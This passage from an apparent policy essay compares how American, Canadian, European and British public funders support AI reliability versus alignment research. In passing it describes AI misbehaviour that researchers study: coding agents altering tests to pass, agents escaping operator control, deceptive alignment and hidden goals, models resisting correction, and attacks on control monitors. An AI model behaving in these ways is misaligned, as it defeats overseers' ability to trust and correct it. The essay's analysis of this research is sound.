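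Uplift matters more as models improve, but the person in the experiment chooses the goal and decides how to use the help, so the study cannot show what the model would do if it pursued a goal of its own.

### Loss of control

If commercial aims explain CAISI's priorities, we would expect it to do little about AI systems that escape their operators' control. CAISI has mostly done less on this than on testing and security, but there are important exceptions.

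CAISI researches agents that cheat in evaluations to get higher scores. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might, for example, alter the tests instead of repairing the program. Anyone who buys or sells AI systems based on test scores needs to know about this, and so do alignment researchers, because such an agent pursues the score instead of what its developers wanted. The demand for trustworthy measurements has therefore led a standards institute to study a simple form of misalignment. Deceptive alignment would be harder to find this way.

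The clearest exception came in October 2026, when CAISI and two security agencies set out ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set for them. They cover preparation, monitoring, shutting the agent down, checking containment before restarting it, and telling the government and the public. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also reported on a May meeting of more than 400 people that covered unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse.

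The guidance counts as AI control in the narrower sense because it assumes an agent may act against its operator's wishes even without an outside attacker. It followed months of news about agents behaving in unintended ways, including some that had escaped their makers' control, so loss of control was by then a demonstrable risk. This suggests that CAISI's mandate delays such work until something goes wrong rather than excluding it permanently. The delay could be dangerous if the first demonstration of some future failure is itself a catastrophe.

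Under the three-way test, these incidents occur now and grow as agents become more capable. The practices would also apply to very capable agents, but a company can follow them only if its monitors detect when something has gone wrong. They include no method for training an agent whose goals include staying within its limits.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the report, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination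 problems with the Commerce Department, and wanted the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent head, and NIST's head was filling in. The administration had removed one director within days in April, and the replacement had resigned a few months later.

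There is a reasonable case for the move. Earlier in the year the administration had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. Officials who work beside the president's advisers might have more influence and get more funding.

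Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. That would be bad for safety and could also defeat the commercial purpose of testing. The hospital in the example pays more for good software because it believes the test. A foreign hospital already has some reason to doubt a test from an American agency charged with promoting American AI, and would have more if political appointees could hold back bad results. The centre's independence therefore helps a government that wants to sell AI, although the benefits come later than those of a favourable report.

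CAISI's recent publishing record is somewhat concerning. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The centre has kept issuing guidance, and its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI may have published that assessment just before the halt. If it came afterwards, the halt may have exempted reports on foreign competitors, as would be expected if the motive were purely commercial.

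### Research money in Europe, Singapore and China

If commercial aims produce this emphasis, it should also appear in other places that want to sell AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system to the official European standards can more easily show that it meets the Act's requirements, and can then sell the system across the bloc. In 2021 the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, opened a call for work on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency". The second half of the call's title was an explicit commercial aim, "Scientific excellence boosting industrial competitiveness".

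Singapore committed S$50 million in 2022 to a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The government also developed AI Verify, a toolkit that lets companies test their own systems and show customers the results. This fits the earlier calculation, in which alignment research was a poor investment for a country of Singapore's size.

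China's National Natural Science Foundation has funded a major research plan on explainable and generally applicable AI methods. It also listed the value and safety alignment of large models as a topic in a call on generative AI. That topic is closer to superhuman alignment, but "value alignment" could equally mean making today's chatbots follow official rules about content.

None of these titles mentions scalable oversight or deceptive alignment. Their wording supports the commercial explanation best in Europe and least in China, where the funder is a science council and the interest in explainability may be mainly scientific. Titles are weak evidence of what projects study, though. A European team could win funding for "verifiable robustness" and use it to study whether a model that judges other models' work can be fooled, just as an AI Forge team could study deception under a military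 heading.

### Whether measuring danger prepares for superhuman AI

CAISI's defenders can reply that managing superhuman systems requires first measuring what they can do. A government has to know when a model crosses a dangerous threshold before it can restrict the model or demand stronger containment. IFP gives the example of deciding how capable a freely downloadable model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. Test results could also raise officials' estimates of AI risk, which would make alignment research look like a better investment to them.

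This is a good argument for funding evaluations, but finding a risk does not give developers a way to fix it. If a test shows that a model helps novices with dangerous biology, its developer can restrict access, remove some material from the training data or improve the model's refusals. A developer can also withhold a model found to have hidden goals, but does not know how to train a replacement that reliably lacks them.

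How much this matters depends on how often training produces a model with hidden goals. Suppose a developer tests each new model, releases it if it passes, and otherwise trains another by the same method. Suppose also that models without hidden goals always pass. The table gives the share of released models that would have hidden goals.

| Share of trained models with hidden goals | If tests catch 80% of them | If tests catch 95% of them |
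|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% |

A fairly good test prevents most of the harm if only 10% of models have hidden goals. But if 90% do, almost a third of released models will have hidden goals even with an excellent test. In that case, alignment research that lowered the share of models with hidden goals from 90% to 50% would do more good than raising the test's detection rate from 80% to 95%.

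The table probably overstates how well testing works. A developer who keeps training models until one passes may select for models that are good at passing. Superhuman models would also be harder to catch, since the examiners could no longer judge their work. To keep detection rates high, CAISI would need scalable oversight and better ways to find deception. A government that wanted only to measure superhuman AI would therefore still have to fund part of superhuman alignment.

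## Science grants in the United States and Canada

Almost everything that NSF and Canada's AI safety research programme have funded concerns failures that already occur. Neither funder has to equip an army or win export customers, so both should favour reliability research much less if governments supported it only to meet those needs. National interest therefore cannot be the only reason governments favour this research.

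These funders have some national motives. NSF's review criteria include national security and economic competitiveness among nine examples of benefits to society. Canada's AI minister said the country's first safety grants would help it lead the G7 in growth. But these motives are of little help to a reviewer choosing between two proposals about robots.

### What NSF asked for

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth $20 million over two years. "Learning-enabled" describes anything with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, contributed $5 million from its budget for risks from advanced AI, and the foundation Good Ventures was also a partner. The negotiations took a year, according to the online announcement *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*.

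NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, treats a system as safe if undesirable behaviour does not arise once people use it. Such behaviour includes obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent ones, such as reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The supply-planning agent that learned to hoard fuel is an example of the last kind. NSF therefore recognised a central alignment problem three years before DARPA listed it in AI Forge.

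Superhuman alignment research fitted this definition, but other terms of the call made it hard to propose. Each team had to define safety precisely for its whole system, list its assumptions about the environment, and plan a test of whether its techniques delivered that safety. NSF would return unread any proposal for more than $800,000 that did not include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. As at DARPA, such terms suit a team working on the drone's classifier far better than one working on the reactor proof, because the second team could not measure its error rate on proofs that nobody can check.

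NSF also excluded research on securing AI against adversaries, which DARPA and CAISI pay for. NSF mostly funded research on preventing accidents, so an agency's mandate seems to affect which kind of reliability research it funds.

### How a review panel can produce a skew

An NSF programme officer reads each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts in its fields. The officer considers their advice and recommends to a division director which proposals to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews, but NSF made the decisions.

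A broad call leaves the choice of topics largely to applicants. If 90 robotics groups and ten alignment groups apply, an unbiased panel that funds a tenth of each will fund nine robotics projects and one alignment project. The three-month window for writing first proposals favoured groups that already had a suitable project.

Reviewers can add to this imbalance. Suppose five of them score proposals out of 5. An alignment proposal gets a 5 from the one reviewer who knows the field and a 3 from each of the others, for an average of 3.4. A robotics proposal that gets a 4 from everyone beats it. Choosing reviewers who know the applicant's field reduces this problem, but only if enough of them exist.

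Most of the grantees had their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of the grantees. Control theorists study how to keep a machine on course, cyber-physical researchers study computers that run physical equipment, and formal methods researchers prove that software meets a specification. All three groups can readily state safety as a precise condition, such as a drone never hitting the ceiling, so they were well placed to meet NSF's terms. NSF keeps reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether panels rejected alignment proposals or received hardly any.

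### Twenty NSF projects under the three-way test

NSF announced 11 projects worth a total of $10.9 million in the first round. The awards date from 2023, and *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported two of them that December. All 11 address failures that occur now, and none is limited to failures that people cannot judge. As with AI Forge's challenges, a project gets a "yes" for growth if its summary suggests that the failure gets worse as AI improves.

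| Universities | Failure the project addresses | Grows with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | A model meets data unlike anything in its training | No |
| Princeton | A self-driving car or home robot acts unsafely | No |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | AI in a power system fails during a rare event | No |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | A system that learns by trial and error does something dangerous | No |
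| Pennsylvania | A robot that learns from what it perceives breaks its safety limits | No |
| Harvard | Generative AI strays from its intended behaviour | Yes |
| Illinois, South Carolina | An autonomous system meets an unknown obstacle | No |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | A system takes risks while learning about a new environment | No |
| Virginia | A self-driving car fails in a rare but realistic situation | No |
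| Nebraska, Augusta | An autonomous vehicle hits a car, cyclist or pedestrian | No |
| UCLA, Illinois | A generative model behaves unexpectedly in critical work | Yes |

NSF capped each project at $1.5 million, so the two with a "yes" received at most $3 million, or 28% of the first round. The Harvard project looks the most promising for superhuman alignment because its title includes generative AI safety "Near and Long Term", but Harvard's speaker at the grantees' meeting in February 2025 discussed the impossibility of strong watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-made. That result matters for tracing AI output but does little to help people supervise a system more capable than they are.

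The programme of that meeting, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists talks on nine projects that are missing from the first announcement and probably come from the second round. Three of the nine concern failures that grow with capability:

- Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, asks how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. The project, which received $439,425, includes "unit tests" for alignment. Such a test might offer a robot pairs of actions and check that it prefers the ones its owner would. Somebody has to know the right answers, and a deceptively aligned system could give them.
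- Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *No Bad Surprises*, study machines whose learned norms differ from those their designers expect, such as a car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. Agility Robotics and Toyota are partners, so companies can influence research even when a science council pays.
- Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, reports that retraining a language model on harmful examples in one language also breaks its safeguards in others. The languages share the parts of the model that hold the safeguards. Copying the damaged parts into a harmless model broke its safeguards too.

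The other six address present failures. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, plan to test their methods on robotic cars in a miniature city. Three more, judging by their titles, cover near-collisions in traffic, robots that help older people at home, and neural networks that process graphs. Another covers systems in which several agents interact, though its full plan might justify a "yes" for growth. The last, *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, has the most misleading title, because Zhang (2025) studies people who change their data to get a better decision from an algorithm, as some welfare applicants in Colombia did to qualify.

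In total, five of the 20 projects concern failures that grow with capability, compared with ten of AI Forge's 15 original challenges. By that benchmark, NSF's awards are skewed toward reliability. The comparison is rough, because it sets funded grants against a list of research questions, and ChatGPT was only three months old when NSF issued its call. Still, a defence agency led AI Forge, so if a military mandate were the main cause of the skew, AI Forge's list should favour reliability more than NSF's awards do.

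Open Philanthropy's part in the programme supports the same conclusion. It contributed about $5 million, enough to fund five projects of the average first-round size on its own. It was concerned about advanced AI, but it let NSF's panels choose the projects, so the portfolio did not focus on advanced AI. It may have accepted this to draw established academics into safety research.

### After the second round

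NSF has archived the programme's page and issued no third call, but the research continues. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for a first-round project that runs until September 2027. The robotic-car project ends the same month, according to CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*.

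The grantees' meeting also included specialists in language models and machine learning theory, to correct for the narrow range of fields. Alur and colleagues argue that governments should fund AI safety because companies struggle to make money from it. Their proposed agenda adds attacks on AI agents, models that reason at length, and interpretability as a defence. They also ask how a group of cooperating agents can avoid being persuaded by one that is wrong, a problem that also affects debate. But none of the representative questions in their summary is about judging work that exceeds human expertise.

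NSF also funds safety research outside this programme. *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, for example, is a separate NSF grant of $599,969. NSF is also a partner in AI Forge, where it helps fund research on a predetermined list of questions.

### Canada's three sets of grants

Canada made three sets of grants that differ mainly in what the funder asked for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, the same initials as the American centre) gave 27 million Canadian dollars to CIFAR, a research charity, to run an independent research programme. In 2025 CIFAR awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). CIFAR said its concerns ranged from biased algorithms and deepfakes to the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

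Ten of the 12 were one-year "Catalyst" projects with $100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Five concern failures that grow with capability. Their topics are monitoring AI agents, teaching agents to reason about human norms, automatically finding attacks on language models, helping programmers control AI coding tools, and turning training manuals into formal rules for agents. The others cover foreign disinformation, false entries in the databases behind search tools, leaks of private data, automated chemistry laboratories, and testing models that handle several kinds of data. The chemistry project would also get a "yes" if automated laboratories become more dangerous as they become more independent.

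Two of these projects come close to superhuman alignment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is training AI to propose hidden reasons behind what people say and to evaluate how accurate those reasons are. He aims to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents. It would serve superhuman alignment if it could catch errors that human supervisors miss, but it might only prevent simpler failures, such as an AI office assistant emailing a password. Gillian Hadfield's project uses debate to improve how agents reason about norms when people's values conflict, rather than to help people supervise AI.

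The remaining $1.4 million of the 2025 money apparently went to two larger networks, one on AI-made evidence in court and one on inequality between languages. The five growth projects, 42% of the 12 projects, therefore received only 21% of the money. The network on court evidence could also count as a growth project, because fake evidence gets more convincing as AI improves. If it does count, and the two networks received equal amounts, the growth projects' share of the money rises to 50%.

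In February 2026 CIFAR committed $1 million specifically to alignment by joining an international fund led by the British institute. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each get $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Three of them concern failures that grow as AI systems become more capable.

Linglong Kong's project is the closest to superhuman alignment. It examines whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists correction, for example through deceptive alignment, and whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Zhijing Jin will use game theory to look for guarantees against misaligned behaviour when several AI agents work together.

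Bei Jiang studies failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. For example, one prompt in 10,000 might be of a risky type, and a model might fail on one in 100 of those, or one in a million prompts overall. Testers would almost certainly see no failures in 10,000 random prompts, but they would see about 100 if all 10,000 were risky. They could then divide that failure rate by 10,000 to estimate the overall rate. This works only if testers can find the risky type and the model behaves normally during the test.

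The fourth project uses simulated physics data to study how AI learns. It names no particular failure, so the three-way test hardly applies.

A month later CIFAR awarded over $1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists topics such as Indigenous control of data, misinformation, and how repeated chats with an AI change political attitudes. Two of the eight projects address failures that grow as AI becomes more capable. One would certify AI for professional roles as models develop "increasingly superhuman yet unpredictable capabilities", and the other would test safeguards against advanced AI that manipulates public consultations.

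Counting grants by keyword would misclassify two projects as work on superhuman alignment. Michael Inzlicht's project uses "deceptive alignment" in its title to mean a chatbot winning a patient's unwarranted trust through simulated empathy, which a model can do without any hidden goal. Another project, on "democratic alignment", would let communities vote on how a model should behave. This helps decide what goals to give the model but does not address whether it will pursue them.

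The table compares the NSF awards with the three Canadian sets, leaving out the two networks.

| Grants | Projects | Failure grows with capability | Failure arises only where people cannot judge the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, first round | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| NSF, second round | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Canada, general, 2025 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Canada, alignment, 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Canada, social questions, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

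The Canadian shares range from a quarter to three-quarters, even though one charity awarded all the grants with money from one government. The minister defended the alignment grants in much the same terms as the first set, as a source of economic resilience and Canadian leadership. The samples are small, but they suggest that what a funder asks for and which fields it invites affect the portfolio more than the national motive ministers give.

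The last column shows that none of the 42 projects is specifically about work that people cannot judge, though some may help with this in ways their short summaries don't mention. This result is harder to dismiss than the others. Funders can ask for such research, and Schmidt Sciences' philanthropic call *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes oversight where people cannot directly evaluate whether a system is correct or safe.

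### Would more public money fill the field with useless work?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, would rather the field had no funding than public funding. Wentworth thinks the politicians at the top of a public funding system understand almost nothing about alignment, so they will distribute money for political reasons or defer to the recognised experts.

Deferring to experts fails because average researchers, who outnumber the best ones, determine which work succeeds in a field. If a government spent $100 billion on alignment, Wentworth expects that more than 90% of the field would soon consist of projects with little bearing on the problem. The people running those projects would then review everyone's papers and grants by standards unrelated to solving alignment. Cancer research survives similar waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment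 has no comparable test.

Wentworth illustrates the result with a folk tale. A farmer ties a ribbon around the tree that hides a leprechaun's gold and goes to fetch a shovel. When the farmer returns, every tree has a ribbon. Similarly, governments might still fund good alignment research, but newcomers and officials could no longer find it. Wentworth also objects that the money would speed up AI capabilities. Without this second objection, Wentworth would be much less sure that public funding does net harm.

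One critic replied that universities support specialised, long-term research that politicians do not understand. France pays for many secure academic posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the top prize in mathematics, against 15 for the much larger United States. An obvious objection is that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems. The critic also said that private grantmakers rely mostly on superficial markers and rarely study technical details, so public officials may not be much worse. Another participant pointed out that machine learning is a huge and largely public field that still progresses, perhaps because experiments expose bad ideas and leading conferences reject about three-quarters of papers.

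The NSF and Canadian awards support parts of Wentworth's argument. NSF deferred to experts, and the experts funded work that resembled their own. Most of that work has clear tests, as Wentworth would expect. Canada's "deceptive alignment" project is mislabeled.

The NSF grantees mostly did ordinary research on robots, vehicles and power systems under the heading of safety, as their summaries show, rather than presenting useless work as alignment. Canada's alignment grants show that a public funder can get relevant proposals by asking for them, though it is too early to tell how good the research is. Neither country's grants can test Wentworth's main prediction, since NSF's $10 million a year is one ten-thousandth of the $100 billion he considers.

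The NSF programme gives limited support to the reply about private grantmakers. Open Philanthropy put $5 million into the programme without choosing the projects, so private money did not protect that portfolio from the preferences of academic reviewers. But the portfolio is little evidence of what Open Philanthropy would have picked itself.

### Karnofsky's caution about governments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a more limited case for caution in 2023. He was nervous about most ways governments could get involved in developing or regulating AI because nobody knew much about the situations that would matter most. He also thought governments find it harder than companies to drop rules and programmes that no longer make sense, and that they focus too much on building powerful AI before other countries do and too little on shared dangers.

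Karnofsky was less cautious about research grants, and listed funding alignment research through NSF and DARPA, ideally on the most crucial problems, among the steps that seemed worthwhile and fairly safe. The NSF awards suggest that it is hard to direct grants to those problems. Over two rounds of "safety" funding, NSF supported almost no work on the hardest supervision problems, even though its partner worries about advanced AI.

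NSF stopped after two rounds of grants, and Canada's Catalyst and alignment projects began with one year of funding, so the worry that programmes outlive their purpose does not fit these grants well.

Karnofsky's concern about rivalry looks better founded, since AI Forge grew out of a plan to win a race. Yet AI Forge's challenges are closer to superhuman alignment than NSF's earlier awards. Rivalry may still make governments build dangerous systems faster, which Karnofsky feared most, even as it leads them to ask better questions about safety.

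## The United Kingdom's money for alignment

The British government has funded alignment research, which a self-interested government is supposed to neglect. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent, with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute says on the fund's website that it is funding this work because today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably not be good enough for future systems.

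Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied, which is evidence against the idea that alignment grants are scarce elsewhere because hardly anyone proposes such work. The institute invited 101 of them to submit full proposals, and funding all 101 at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £45 million. Some of the 41 it then turned down were presumably weak, but there were probably enough good projects for a somewhat larger fund. If NSF's panels saw few alignment proposals, that may be because NSF asked for other kinds of work.

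### Stopping harmful actions and preventing attempts

Projects have to address one of two questions listed in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. For the coding agent that hides a login on a company's servers, an answer to the first question might be a monitor that finds the login before the software goes live. An answer to the second would be a training method that produces agents with no tendency to hide one.

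Under the three-way test, both questions concern failures that grow with capability, and the design question also covers AI whose work people cannot judge. Neither question mentions a customer, a mission or a failure that already occurs.

The AI Security Institute wrote a separate list of problems for each discipline, to attract researchers from many fields. A lot of the problems concern scalable oversight and debate. The institute said this reflected what its own teams and their collaborators had worked on, and that other areas might matter just as much. Its chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, one of the three researchers who proposed debate.

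The AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists problems for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. This work is very different from testing a drone in fog. It aims to find formal guarantees for oversight methods, or proofs that no guarantee is possible. One known weakness of debate, an oversight method, is that a dishonest AI system can present a 1,000-step argument with a single flaw that nobody can find. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, there is only about a 37% chance that they all are. An honest opponent may therefore have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to identify a faulty step, and the human supervisor may declare the wrong winner.

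In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each step instead of having to locate the flaw. The computation this takes depends on how many layers the argument has, how many parts each step divides into and how much error the supervisor will accept. The institute would like theorists to reduce this computation or find out whether that is possible.

Such theorems may not carry over to real neural networks. Irving and several colleagues, who have since left to found the non-profit alignment organisation Resolution, acknowledge that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe strategies the theory identifies. An agency that based its funding on demonstrated results would have good reason to hesitate over this work. The institute funds it because a guarantee might still apply when nobody can check the answers.

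### Five projects under the three-way test

The institute described three of the funded projects to illustrate the portfolio's range. Stanford's department of management science and engineering described two more.

| Project | Failure it addresses | Occurs now | Grows with capability | Only where people cannot judge the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A model deceives people or picks up bad behaviour from human writing | Yes | Yes | No |
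| Mechanism and information design | An agent's behaviour changes in unwanted ways as it adapts to its users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Precision optimisation | Training settles on a solution that nobody predicted | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Training produces a misaligned system that could cause a catastrophe | No | Yes | No |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | An agent's training data misrepresent what people want | Yes | Yes | No |

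All five address failures that grow with capability, as do three of the four Canadian projects supported by the same fund. That makes eight out of nine, compared with five of NSF's 20. None of the nine is limited to work beyond human judgement, but they are not a random sample, and an agenda with so many questions about debate probably led to some grants that meet the strict definition.

Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Ordinary training gives a language model a company's boast and a measured fact in much the same form. One part of Scientist AI tracks where each statement came from and how trustworthy the source is, so the model might learn that a manufacturer called its reactor safe without concluding that it is.

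The project also divides reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, since a system that pursues no goals has less reason to deceive. A checker that could find errors people miss would help with superhuman alignment. But a written exchange can leave out some of the computation that produced it, so people would still need evidence that the checker was reliable.

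Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, which comes to rest in whichever valley it reaches. Silverstein and a colleague developed Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction and keeps moving. Its position then follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely training is to end in a given region.

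This could help with deceptive alignment. An honest network and a deceptive one may score equally well in training. If developers knew the odds of getting each, they might be able to change those odds and lower the share of trained models with hidden goals. The project will test whether its method can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions toward more complicated, aligned ones. Knowing the odds for a region helps only if someone can tell which regions contain the misaligned networks, which may be harder than estimating the odds.

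The mechanism design project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, draws on the fact that developers can decide what an AI agent remembers, whereas employers can't do this with employees. For example, an auditor could ask an agent about the same payment 50 times, erase its memory after each answer and look for contradictions. Bergemann and Morris want to work out which rules and memories would keep an agent's behaviour within acceptable limits. Much of this work would be useful to any company that deploys agents, so the project is a good example of a joint product.

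### Who paid

The Alignment Project has foreign and private partners as well as British public ones. Its founding partners included two other British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), along with Canadian institutions, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Others, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, joined in February 2026.

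OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. Canada's million dollars comes to roughly £0.5 million. That leaves about £21 million from the British government and the other donors combined, so the British public share must be lower. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), does not specify how much of the original £15 million was British public money or whether that sum included Amazon's credits.

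Pooling money can change what a self-interested government should choose. The $100 million alignment programme in the earlier example lowers the chance of everyone dying by 20 in 100 million. Britain has 69 million people, so the programme would be worth about $196 million to it, using the American value of a life. Reliability research would return $300 million for the same money, so Britain acting alone should choose reliability. If partners pay 40%, Britain spends only $60 million on alignment and gives up $180 million in returns from reliability research, which is less than the $196 million it gains, so alignment becomes the better choice.

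This works only if the partners would not have paid for similar research anyway. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the donors, exists to support AI safety, so its contribution may have added little to total funding for such research worldwide. OpenAI's may have added more, since the company said it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

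Company money may also make the institute less independent. The institute tests the models of companies that give it early access, and OpenAI now pays for part of its grant programme. But OpenAI probably had little influence on the research questions, because it joined publicly only when the institute announced the winners.

The fund's first £15 million, worth about $20 million, was a large sum for this field. It came from a coalition led by one government institute. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had made about $12 million in grants for technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

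### The institute's other grants and its own research

The institute runs two smaller grant programmes. Its systemic safety grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* that the awards are worth up to £200,000 each. Most of these projects would probably count as work on present failures under the three-way test, though a failure in a power grid becomes more serious as operators hand more decisions to AI.

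The £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, also with grants of up to £200,000. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists its priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes monthly payments in arrears, conditional on milestone reports. This resembles DARPA's staged payments, so paying in stages does not always rule out alignment research.

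The Alignment Project accounts for three-quarters of the roughly £36 million in the three programmes. British public bodies put 70% of their money across the three programmes into alignment if they provided £21 million of the project's funding, and 36% if they provided only £5 million. Either share would be large by the standard of NSF's awards.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its in-house work is more mixed. Even if British taxpayers contributed £21 million to the Alignment Project and the institute spent it all in one year, that would be only about a third of its annual budget. In October 2026 the institute featured research on how AI persuades people and a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities, which found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both examine what models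 can do, much like the American centre's evaluations.

When the institute's control team started work, no AI developer had safeguards against its own models escaping control, Irving (2026) recalls in *Reflections on AISI*. The researchers therefore had to simulate the defences, with one team building safeguards and another attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. A government laboratory can evidently start work on a failure before buyers ask for protection from it.

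In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Challenge Fund opened within a month, with control and alignment among its priorities, and the Alignment Project followed five months after the renaming. If a security mandate pushed research toward reliability, alignment should have become a lower priority instead.

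The new name may even have helped alignment research, because the fund's questions describe misaligned AI as a danger to "collective security". Work on bias is harder to describe that way. The change therefore seems to have hurt bias research, which addresses present harms, without protecting reliability research from competition. However, the name change is weak evidence about cause, because the institute was already studying loss of control and might have expanded alignment research under its old name.

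### Security, trust and a competitive edge

British ministers presented the Alignment Project as serving the national interest. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when it launched, said alignment was central to safeguarding national security and protecting the British public. The government also promised growth, better public services and skilled jobs. It said solving alignment would remove a barrier to adopting AI and "maintain Britain's competitive edge".

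Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the same argument in February 2026, calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

The argument about trust justifies product testing much better than alignment research, since a hospital will not trust its X-ray software more because of a theorem about debates between superhuman systems. Alignment research could build public trust in the longer term, especially if news of agents escaping control discourages customers. But a minister who cared only about adoption this year would have little reason to spend £1 million on complexity theory.

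The government made much the same case for the Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the government said the fund would protect national security, strengthen public confidence and increase adoption. The announcement stressed misuse and failures in critical systems. As in Canada, ministers' speeches therefore do not reliably show what a programme will fund.

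A better explanation for the Alignment Project's contents is that technical staff wrote the questions. The agenda leans toward debate because the staff had worked on debate. They also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Outside experts and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. NSF, by contrast, let applicants choose their topics, and military and intelligence agencies helped set AI Forge's questions.

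Irving's account suggests that government friction decreased over time because staff who used the freedom they had to produce results tended to be given more. Those results included advice on the wording of international safety commitments and evaluations of new models that officials wanted to read. Near-term testing may therefore have indirectly helped fund alignment research by making ministers more willing to trust the people who proposed it. Taylor (2026) adds in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute also benefits Britain by keeping it in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

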